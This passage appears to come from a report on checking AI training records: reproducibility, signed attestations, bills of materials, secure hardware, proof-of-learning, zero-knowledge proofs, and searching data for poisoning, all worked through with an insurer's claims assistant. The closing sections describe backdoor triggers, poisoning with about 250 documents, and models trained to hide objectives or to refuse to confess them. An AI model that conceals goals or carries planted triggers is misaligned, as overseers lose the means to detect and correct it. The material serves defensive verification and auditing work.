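The released model therefore descends from two architectures. Its training covered 6.437 trillion tokens, not counting the rescue attempts or an abandoned final phase of 1.074 trillion tokens whose data included the leaked test questions. A reviewer with only the last settings file would miss most of this history.

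That abandoned phase had a second fault. To shuffle the data cheaply, the team's software used the formula

new position = (a × old position + b) mod N

where N is the number of items and a shares no factor with N. With ten items, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1 and b = 0 the items stay in their original order. A very small or very large a leaves long runs of similar items together. If the insurer sorted its claims by type and used such a value, the assistant might see all the flood claims in one stretch.

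Near step 190,000 of Marin's training run, the training loss shifted and never returned to its old level, but the loss on separate validation data didn't change. The team inferred from these curves that the training data had changed and the model was still sound. When it repeated the phase with the data better shuffled, the shift disappeared.

An account from memory is less reliable than such curves. Marin warns that it wrote its retrospective on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model after the run and that it may contain minor inaccuracies. The summary gives one increase in batch size as 50%, but the detailed section gives it as threefold. The settings file from the run should resolve this. The missing checkpoints are a harder problem. The team kept one only every 20,000 steps, which is 84 to 336 billion tokens depending on the batch size, so anyone looking for the start of a fault can narrow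 it down only to an interval of that length.

Marin's latest run has gone more smoothly. The model has 535 billion parameters and finished its main training on 5 November 2026. Early in the run, Open Athena, the non-profit behind the project, announced a public forecast of the result in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), based on runs 300 times smaller. A public forecast makes it harder to explain away a disappointing outcome. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, calls the run "almost boringly" good and notes that the system recovers from hardware failures automatically. Automatic recovery makes an automatic log more important, because a job may restart when no engineer is watching.

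*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) includes a loss curve marked with five changes made during the run, two of them to the data mix. Dial also describes a fault that the team caught before launch by running many trials and checking the plots by hand. In about one run in ten, an arithmetic error made part of the model collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. A short trial could easily have missed the error, but at that rate an affected run of the full length, about 390,000 steps, would have hit it about 39 times.

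These logs mostly show whether training worked. A model with a smooth loss curve can still pay fraudulent claims, because the loss is an average over the training data, which may contain nothing similar to the fraudster's invoice.

### Why a rerun may not give the same model

A reviewer who checks the training record by retraining the model from it may get a model that differs from the released one, even if the record is complete.

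One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the total. Rounding to three significant figures after each step gives:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and add them in an order that varies with the setup. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a finished model's outputs can differ with the type and number of GPUs and the batch size, even if the prompt and software are identical. In training, a small difference can grow because it alters the parameters that the next step starts from.

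In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two programs can compute noticeably different probabilities for the same text, which can affect what the model learns. An insurer that trained its assistant this way would have to record both programs and how each divided the model among its GPUs.

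Engineers can remove much of the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues reproduced seven models exactly by recording the random choices in training jobs, replaying them, and patching the remaining sources of variation. Hall, Zhou and Liang designed Marin's training software, described in *Levanter* (2023), to give identical results from the same configuration, even after an interruption. But such guarantees generally hold for one platform and software release, and may fail on another type of GPU.

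Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, used Ai2's public records to repeat the first two stages of OLMo 3's training on Google's chips, with different software. They started from Ai2's untrained parameters and matched its results on held-out text, which the model had not trained on. They did not try to match every bit. Repetition within their own setup was more exact. After a machine failed, the job repeated 127 steps and the logged loss was the same to three decimal places.

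At one stage the rerun seemed to be doing better than the original, judging by its training loss. Tests on held-out text showed that the apparent improvement came from a bug in the data-loading software, which had let the model memorise some of the training data.

The successful match is good evidence that Ai2's records are largely correct, but it cannot confirm every detail. Amirkhanyan and colleagues simplified two parts of the recipe and still matched the results, so an error of similar size in the records could have gone unnoticed.

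Exact reproduction requires at least a second training run. Dial planned to train the 535-billion-parameter model for about 80 days on 768 Nvidia GB200 processors, or roughly 1.5 million processor-hours. An exact repeat would probably also need the same hardware and software versions, and might require slower arithmetic. Few reviewers could afford this, and the insurer can't attempt it for its base model.

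Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat. If the insurer's job runs on eight GPUs for six hours, a rerun takes 48 GPU-hours. The most informative reruns would use different seeds, as Marin did with some of its Delphi test models. Suppose five runs make 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 wrong payments on the same 2,000 test claims, where the limit of one in 1,000 allows two. If the insurer releases the best run and reports only its score, the assistant appears to make half the wrong payments allowed, although the five runs averaged 2.8, which is over the limit. Some of the best run's advantage may be luck with those claims, so the insurer should test it again on new ones.

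The insurer also has to keep the model file, because the seed and settings may not be enough to recreate it. If the insurer corrects the labels for slow leaks and trains again, the new model may also differ on burst pipes and storm damage. The team can use the lineage graph to find the faulty labels, but it needs a full retest to find out whether correcting them made anything else worse.

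## Proving that the records belong to the deployed model

Even if every entry in the insurer's file on release 3 is true, the file is no evidence about the claims assistant when the server that pays claims runs a different model. An engineer may have copied the wrong checkpoint, or a hosting company may have substituted a smaller model to save money. A reviewer who reads only the file would not notice the mismatch, because the file contains no error.

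Some substitutions are deliberate. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It also cites research on datasets stored at web addresses, where an attacker who buys an expired address can replace the data.

A reviewer wants to know whether the deployed model is the one the insurer tested, and whether it was produced from the recorded data and settings. The reviewer can answer the first question by comparing files. The second is much harder to answer because, as the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes, retraining generally doesn't reproduce the same weights (the model's trained parameters).

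### Hashes and signatures

The insurer starts by hashing every file in the release. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct a file with a given hash. If the weights on the server have the same hash as the weights in the test report, the reviewer can treat them as the same file.

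A hash does not show who recorded it, and someone who can replace the model can often replace the list of hashes stored beside it. To make such a change detectable, the insurer signs the list digitally with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the list. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the list, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact list. It doesn't show that the list is true, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything.

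Hashing a large model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor that worked through the file from start to finish. Their own system can use a Merkle tree, which cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For four blocks:

final hash = hash(hash(hash(A), hash(B)), hash(hash(C), hash(D)))

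A GPU can hash many blocks at once, and the fastest version ran up to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The GPU also hashes the weights after they reach its memory, so it can detect changes someone made to the stored file shortly before the system loaded it.

### Attestations for each step

The Open Source Security Foundation and others offer tools for signing finished models. But a signature on stored weights doesn't cover the training data or the answers the model later gives, as Sharif notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

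The in-toto framework extends signing to the steps that produced the file. Whoever carries out a step creates an attestation, a signed statement that lists the hashes of the files involved and describes what was done to them. The project owner writes a policy that sets the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. For the assistant, the policy might require a data engineer to filter the claims before fine-tuning, and the hash of the filtered claims to appear among the inputs to fine-tuning. If that hash is missing, someone has changed the claims after filtering or used a different set. Attestations record the same links as a lineage graph but are harder to forge.

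Many teams sign their attestations with Sigstore, a free service for signing software. Sigstore ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. The insurer can search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades that process for software builds:

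- **Build level 1:** a record of how the software was built exists, but it may be incomplete or easy to forge.
- **Build level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- **Build level 3:** the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

The last condition matters for training too. If the insurer's training script can read the signing key, anyone who can edit the script can sign a false record. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) observed in *Atlas* that developers had begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning, though it was designed for ordinary software.

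### Checking the claims assistant's weights

An outside auditor who wants to confirm that release 3 is in service could proceed as follows.

1. Get the insurer's public key from somewhere other than the server under review, since an intruder there could have replaced the key as well as the model.
2. Check the signature on the release's list of files, and check that the policy allows this signer to approve releases.
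3. Confirm that the list is for release 3. Release 2 also has a valid signature, so a server that someone had returned to release 2 would pass a check of the signature alone.
4. Hash the weights on the serving machine, preferably as they load, and compare the result with the list. Look for missing and extra files.
5. Check that the test report gives the same hash for the weights.
6. Find the fine-tuning attestation. It should list these weights as its output, and the base model, the settings file and the set of 52,000 training claims as its inputs.
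7. Repeat the comparison for the assistant's instructions and the code that connects it to the payment service.

Suppose the weights fail at step 4. The list and the test report both give a hash that begins 7c1e, but the hash of the file on the server begins b204. The auditor learns that an engineer compressed the model to run it on cheaper hardware, storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model may behave almost the same as the original, but the insurer has no test results for it. The insurer should treat compression as a step with its own attestation and test the compressed file.

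Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues that evidence should count towards a release only if it concerns the exact version under review and the exact requirements in force. The rule is sound, but repeating every test after each small correction to the policy wording could be expensive for the insurer. Koch would limit the repetition by recording what each piece of evidence depends on.

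A weakness of this procedure is that the auditor needs access to the serving machine and has to trust that the machine they are shown is the one that handles real claims.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the data, models, software and settings that went into an AI system. If the publisher of a base model announces a flaw, the insurer can search its bills of materials for every system that uses that model. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software. CycloneDX later added fields for machine learning, and SPDX 3.0 added fields for models and datasets.

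The standard fields may not be enough. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended CycloneDX 1.5 for research on sensitive data. Its fields include a hash of the model, the source of the training data and its access conditions, and a hash of the packaged software environment. They also include runtime settings such as batch size and numerical precision, which would have exposed the compressed model.

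A bill can look complete when some of its entries are guesses. Koch describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The insurer could do something similar:

| Component | Entry | How the insurer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, version and hash | The publisher declared the name and version; the insurer computed the hash |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | The publisher has not released it |
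| Fine-tuning data | Hash of the 52,000 claims | The training job computed it |
| Instructions and connecting code | Version and hash | The packaging job computed them |
| Payment service | Supplier and version | The supplier declared them |

Two bills of materials for the same system may also differ only because different tools produced them. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which tools for listing software components often produced different lists from the same input. The insurer should therefore use the same version of the same tool for all its releases, or it may mistake a change in the tool for a change in the assistant.

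### AIBoMGen

The insurer could fill in its own bill of materials, but it also wants the release to be approved. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that removes this conflict of interest by having the training platform keep the records. A model developer sends the platform a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform trains the model and signs the bill of materials. The developer can't log in to the training machine or run code on it.

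People who rely on the bill have to trust the platform's operator, software and signing key, as well as the outside service that handles logins, but not the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform.

A job runs in a fixed order:

1. The developer submits the files and settings through the platform's interface.
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files.
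3. The worker trains the model in an isolated software container with few privileges, and records the settings, the software environment and the use of computing resources.
4. It computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the trained model and the performance figures.
5. It puts these hashes in an in-toto attestation and signs it.
6. It creates a bill of materials in CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.
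7. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

Anyone with the bill can ask the platform to check the signatures. They can also submit a file, such as a downloaded model, to see whether its hash matches the recorded one. In the prototype, a single key signs the records of every job, so a stolen key would cast doubt on all of them.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files it records, as expected from comparing hashes, but they do not give the number of trials. Most of their security evaluation is an analysis of possible attacks. For example, a model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it, so the platform opens models in a restricted mode inside the container. An attacker who escaped from the container could still interfere with training before the platform signed the results.

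Creating the bill adds little time to a job. On a single machine with a consumer graphics card, it took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the job made five passes over the data or 100. That added about 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to a job of nearly four minutes. Hashing takes longer for bigger files. If the platform hashed as slowly as Gan and Ghodsi's ordinary processor did, a language model with several billion parameters might add a minute or two, which would still be negligible beside hours of fine-tuning.

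The main drawback is that the platform offers only approved workflows in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for classification and numerical prediction from tables and images. The insurer couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. If the platform supported custom training scripts, developers could run their own code beside the record-keeper, and that code might falsify the record. The bill also doesn't cover anything after training, so the insurer would still have to show that it deployed the resulting file.

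### Using secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A training program inside the environment can then hash the data as it arrives, train the model, hash the weights and put all the hashes in a signed report. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the training program, but not the insurer's system administrators.

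*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) did this with Intel's SGX technology. Producing the evidence added at most 0.32% to training time. But the jobs ran on an ordinary processor, where even small models trained slowly. The largest, an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, took nearly 11 hours. Laminator can also sign test results, including a model's accuracy on inputs designed to fool it. For a robustness claim, signed results may be more useful than proof of training, because an outsider can confirm a particular model's score on a particular test set without receiving the model.

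Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel with several open-source tools, protects a whole virtual machine with Intel's newer TDX technology. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from the finished model back to the data. The team fine-tuned BERT (a small language model) and a search-ranking system built on models with about two billion parameters. Atlas increased training time by less than 8% in preliminary tests. The team acknowledged that GPU support was still incomplete.

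Mithril Security's AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine loads at startup. According to the company's *AICert tech overview*, AICert adds hashes of the training inputs before fine-tuning starts and a hash of the final weights afterward. The chip signs the recorded values, and a verifier compares them with the expected ones. A hash identifies the training data, but someone still has to inspect that data, and for a fine-tuned model the certificate doesn't identify the data used to train the base model. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* therefore overstates what the method can do when it presents it as a way to prove that a model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data.

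Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended Laminator to large language models in *PAL*M*, the nearest match to the insurer's job. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The fine-tuning took about four and a half hours.

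A large dataset may not fit in protected memory, so the program has to read records in random order from an ordinary disk, where someone could alter them between reads. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as it enters protected memory and combine the hashes into a total that doesn't depend on their order. A substituted or repeated record changes the total.

Producing the evidence added 0.2% to the fine-tuning time when the dataset was in protected memory and 1.4% when it was on disk. The baseline was the same job on the same protected machine, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the protection itself. The relative slowdown was larger for tasks that required less computation. For example, counting attributes in a large dataset on disk took 577 minutes with the evidence and 332 without it.

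The experiment used one GPU, whereas the insurer's job uses eight. Chantasantitam and colleagues left training across several machines for future work. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, closes both gaps. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote verifier checks signed reports from the processor and the GPU, and the GPU does not release its encryption keys until the check succeeds.

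Secure hardware has a history of side-channel weaknesses, which let an attacker infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Neither Atlas nor the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues guarantees protection against these attacks or physical tampering. This matters if the insurer owns the machine, because the party the verifier distrusts then has physical access to it. Renting the machine from a cloud provider would reduce that risk, as long as the provider didn't collude with the insurer.

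### Recomputing parts of the training

A verifier can check the training job afterwards instead of protecting it while it runs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines this idea with secure hardware. Fine-tuning runs at full speed on ordinary GPUs and leaves a cryptographic record, and a protected processor later recomputes parts of the training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that needs no special hardware. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. The method was intended to make faking such a record take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

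Since rounding makes honest reruns differ slightly, the verifier has to allow some error. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the error relative to how far the model moved during that stretch of training. Roughly:

relative error = distance between the rerun's result and the recorded checkpoint ÷ distance between the two recorded checkpoints

If the weights moved a distance of 10 during the stretch of training and the rerun ended 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1%. A dishonest trainer can exploit whatever margin of error the verifier allows.

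Repeating every stretch would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only some. Suppose the record has 100 stretches and the verifier picks five at random. If one stretch is false, the chance of catching it is 5%. If ten are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 42%.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) undermined the original scheme by constructing records that pass verification even though they contain steps that honest training could not produce. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* then introduced tests that need less computation, so a verifier can run them on every stretch of training. Together, these tests addressed all the attacks published by then, but this does not prove that no attack can defeat them. The method also assumes that the verifier receives the whole training record, which for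 the insurer would include claimants' personal data.

In *Verde* (2025), several providers run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee finds where they first diverged and recomputes a small part of the job. The referee could find the first disagreement among 1,024 checkpoints in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. The method requires at least one honest provider. Honest providers must also get identical results, so *Verde* comes with software that performs arithmetic in a fixed order on different GPUs. The software supports the Llama family of language models. Because at least two providers have to run the job, the method takes at least twice as much computation as the original job, but less than ten times as much.

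For the insurer, doubling a job of 48 GPU-hours is affordable. Sending past claims to a second company may be harder to justify.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they performed a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The insurer would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the claims and the weights but doesn't reveal them. It would then prove that training on those claims gives those weights. A verifier would need to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but wouldn't need to trust a chip manufacturer or a second provider.

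The obstacle is computing time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often random, and far more complex than producing one answer from a finished model. The system Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, one pass through the insurer's 52,000 claims in batches of 52 would take 1,000 steps and about ten days to prove. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, can prove the main calculations of training within tens of seconds for a model of similar size. Both models are hundreds of times smaller than a typical open-weight language model.

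Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because most parameters stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved the calculations and parameter updates of LoRA fine-tuning for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The insurer would still need a proof for every step of its fine-tuning run.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this cost by proving something else. Although the name refers to a proof of training, the method proves how well a finished model scores:

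1. The auditor chooses the measure, such as the model's average error on a text.
2. The insurer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test examples.
4. The insurer runs the model on them and proves the score.

The order prevents the insurer from tuning the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Checking it takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues added up separate timings of the main operations on artificial numbers, so a complete run may take longer. If each of 2,000 test claims needed its own proof, producing them all would take the insurer about three days.

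The proof applies to a version of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The insurer would therefore have to deploy that version or show that the rounding makes no important difference.

The insurer can follow the same order without advanced cryptography. It can publish the hash of release 3 before the auditor selects the test claims, then let the auditor watch the test. This takes almost no extra work and prevents the insurer from adjusting the model afterwards, though the auditor has to see the claims and the answers.

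| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip makers, the training program, and the absence of physical and side-channel attacks | 0.2–1.4% on top of a protected machine | 8 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning on one GPU |
| Training by several providers | At least one honest provider, and identical arithmetic | 2 to 10 times the original job | Software supports the Llama family |
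| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and its software | 882 seconds per step at 10.1 million parameters | 13 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The cryptography and its software; says nothing about training | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters, from measurements of separate operations |

For a company like the insurer, secure hardware currently looks the most practical of these. Its overhead is low, and researchers have demonstrated it on a fine-tuning job of about the right size. Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a verifier who doesn't trust any hardware, but mainly for a few important checks.

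### What a valid chain proves

If all the checks succeed, the auditor knows which files are in service and that nobody has altered them since they were signed. With secure hardware or a proof of training, the auditor can also be fairly confident that the weights came from the stated data and program, but none of this evidence shows that the assistant works well.

The data may also be bad from the start. Suppose a fraudster has planted 50 false claims from one repair firm, all labelled as payable, among the insurer's past claims. The training job hashes them along with the rest, and the attestation is valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that AIBoMGen would not detect such a dataset, because the platform checks the format of the data but not its quality or the intent behind it.

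If the insurer later discovers the planted claims, the signatures on the releases trained on them will still be valid, because the files haven't changed. The insurer therefore also needs a signed list of withdrawn releases, and the server has to check the latest version of that list before it loads a model.

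## Searching training records for poisoned data and hidden behaviour

Hashes and signatures can't expose the 50 false claims from one repair firm, so a reviewer has to search the training data for them. The dataset's hash only confirms that the reviewer is searching the same 52,000 claims that the training job used.

The false claims may have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. If the assistant has learned to approve anything on this firm's letterhead, it can still score perfectly on a test set that has none of the firm's invoices. A tester would include the letterhead only by luck, but a search of the training data could find it because it appears there 50 times.

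### What access to the training data adds

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. One group trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Auditing teams who didn't know the objective then investigated with behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internals, and analysis of the training data. Several teams identified both the objective and the biases, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

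A likely reason is that training can teach a model to conceal an objective but can't delete the examples that taught the objective from a stored dataset. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model for other researchers and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that it withstands attempts to expose its objective through questioning alone.

Only four teams took part in the original experiment, so the one failure could also reflect that team's skill or some other difference in its access. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as an example of how missing data hampers people who monitor AI systems. The insurer is also missing data about its base model.

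A larger experiment measured how often an auditor can identify a hidden behaviour using only the finished model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

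The success rate also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. It helped less on models trained on example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also been through the stronger form of training against confession.

Unlike a real auditor, the agent had the advantage of knowing there was something to find. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

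### How few documents an attacker needs

Poisoning is the planting of harmful examples in training data. Researchers used to describe it by the share of the data an attacker controls, which one earlier study assumed was 0.1%. If that share is fixed, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more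 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the part of training that the insurer controls. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack worked about as well as before. The insurer therefore can't count on a large number of honest claims to offset the planted ones.

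The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and training a model to approve one firm's invoices might take more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

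### What a random check can find

Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones, and reviewers read 100,000 documents chosen at random. The number of bad documents they can expect to see is

100,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.25

When bad documents are rare, the chance of seeing none is close to exp(−0.25), or 78%. So

chance of finding at least one = 1 − exp(−0.25) ≈ 22%

At 30 seconds a document, the reviewers would spend about 830 hours on a check that would probably find nothing. The insurer's smaller dataset is easier to check:

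| Dataset | Bad items | Items checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents | 250 | 100,000 | 22% |
| 100 million documents | 250 | 1.2 million | 95% |
| 52,000 claims | 50 | 1,000 | 62% |
| 52,000 claims | 50 | 3,100 | 95% |

At three minutes a claim, the last check would take staff 155 hours, which an insurer could afford before a major release.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad item they read. If they recognise only half, the expected number of finds in the first row halves to 0.125 and the chance of finding any falls to 12%. Reviewers could miss a false claim every time if it looks exactly like a true one.

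If reviewers check 100,000 random documents and find none poisoned, they can be 95% confident only that the whole dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 poisoned documents, which is 12 times the number that worked in the poisoning study.

Records of where each item came from let the insurer search more effectively than by reading items at random. The 50 false claims look ordinary one at a time, but they share a repair firm. By counting claims by firm, the insurer might find that all 50 of this firm's claims are labelled payable, while similar firms have a fifth of theirs refused. It could then examine that firm's claims. It can make the same count by claims handler or by the date a claim entered the file. A fraudster who spread the claims across 50 firms would defeat the count by firm, though perhaps not the others.

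### What screening misses

Automatic screening can cover every document, which avoids the sampling problem, but it can still miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

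Checking each batch of data separately can also miss poisoned data that has little effect by itself. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such data can create a backdoor when a developer combines it with clean data.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two datasets that taught models the same false facts in different ways. One dataset misaligned the models more, although the researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the two. The study divides screening methods into filters that examine the data's text and detectors that use the model's own response to the data. The detectors measure only traits that users choose in advance, so they can't screen for unanticipated failures. The misalignment in this study was broad enough for standard tests of the trained model to catch, but a narrow backdoor could escape both the screening and those tests.

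Filtering training data may not remove an unwanted behaviour, even when developers know which behaviour they want to remove. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date. Much of the fine-tuning data was answers written by another model, called the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which examples cause the behaviour.

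The source of a training example can therefore matter even when its text looks harmless. If the insurer uses a language model to write some of its examples, it should record which model and version wrote each one. If a model later became suspect, the insurer could then replace all of that model's examples, which it could not do with a record of the text alone.

### Tracing an output back to its training data

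After a model has done something wrong, investigators can look for the training examples responsible. The simplest method is to search for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds every stretch of an answer that also appears word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It uses an index sorted in advance, so it can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

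Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. If the assistant writes "your policy covers escape of water", thousands of past letters may contain the same words, possibly without any of them explaining why it paid this claim. Some matches are also only loosely related to the answer. Another language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

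The tool can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupts the match. A payment decision may also be just "yes" and an amount, which leaves almost no text to match.

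Influence estimates address cause more directly. The influence of a training example is the difference it makes to the model's behaviour:

influence = behaviour after training with the example − behaviour after training without it

The insurer could measure this by retraining the assistant without each claim in turn, but 52,000 runs of 48 GPU-hours each would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Influence functions instead estimate the difference from gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. According to Liu and colleagues, they work at small scale but need too much computation for datasets of trillions of tokens. The insurer's fine-tuning dataset is much smaller.

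*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses influence estimates to look for poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. It compares each example's influence before and after reversing the sentiment of the text. Most uses of influence estimates need a known behaviour to trace (*Knowingly Wrong*), so they can't replace screening before training.

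There is some evidence that the estimates identify training examples that affect a model's behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to study which harmful examples make a model broadly misaligned. Training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for another 5%.

An estimate still needs testing, which the insurer can do by retraining. Suppose release 3 overpays one repair firm and the estimates point to 50 claims. The insurer removes them and trains five new models with different seeds, because a single new model might differ by chance. This takes 240 GPU-hours. If the overpayment disappears in all five, the 50 claims were very probably contributing to it. If it persists, they may still have contributed, since other claims could cause the same overpayment.

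Near-duplicates cause a similar problem for influence estimates. When 50 claims have the same effect on the model, removing any one barely changes it, so each may appear harmless. The insurer should therefore estimate the influence of groups of claims, such as all those from one firm, as well as of single claims.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

All these searches depend on a fault leaving a recognisable trace in the data or the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a fault can leave none. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details.

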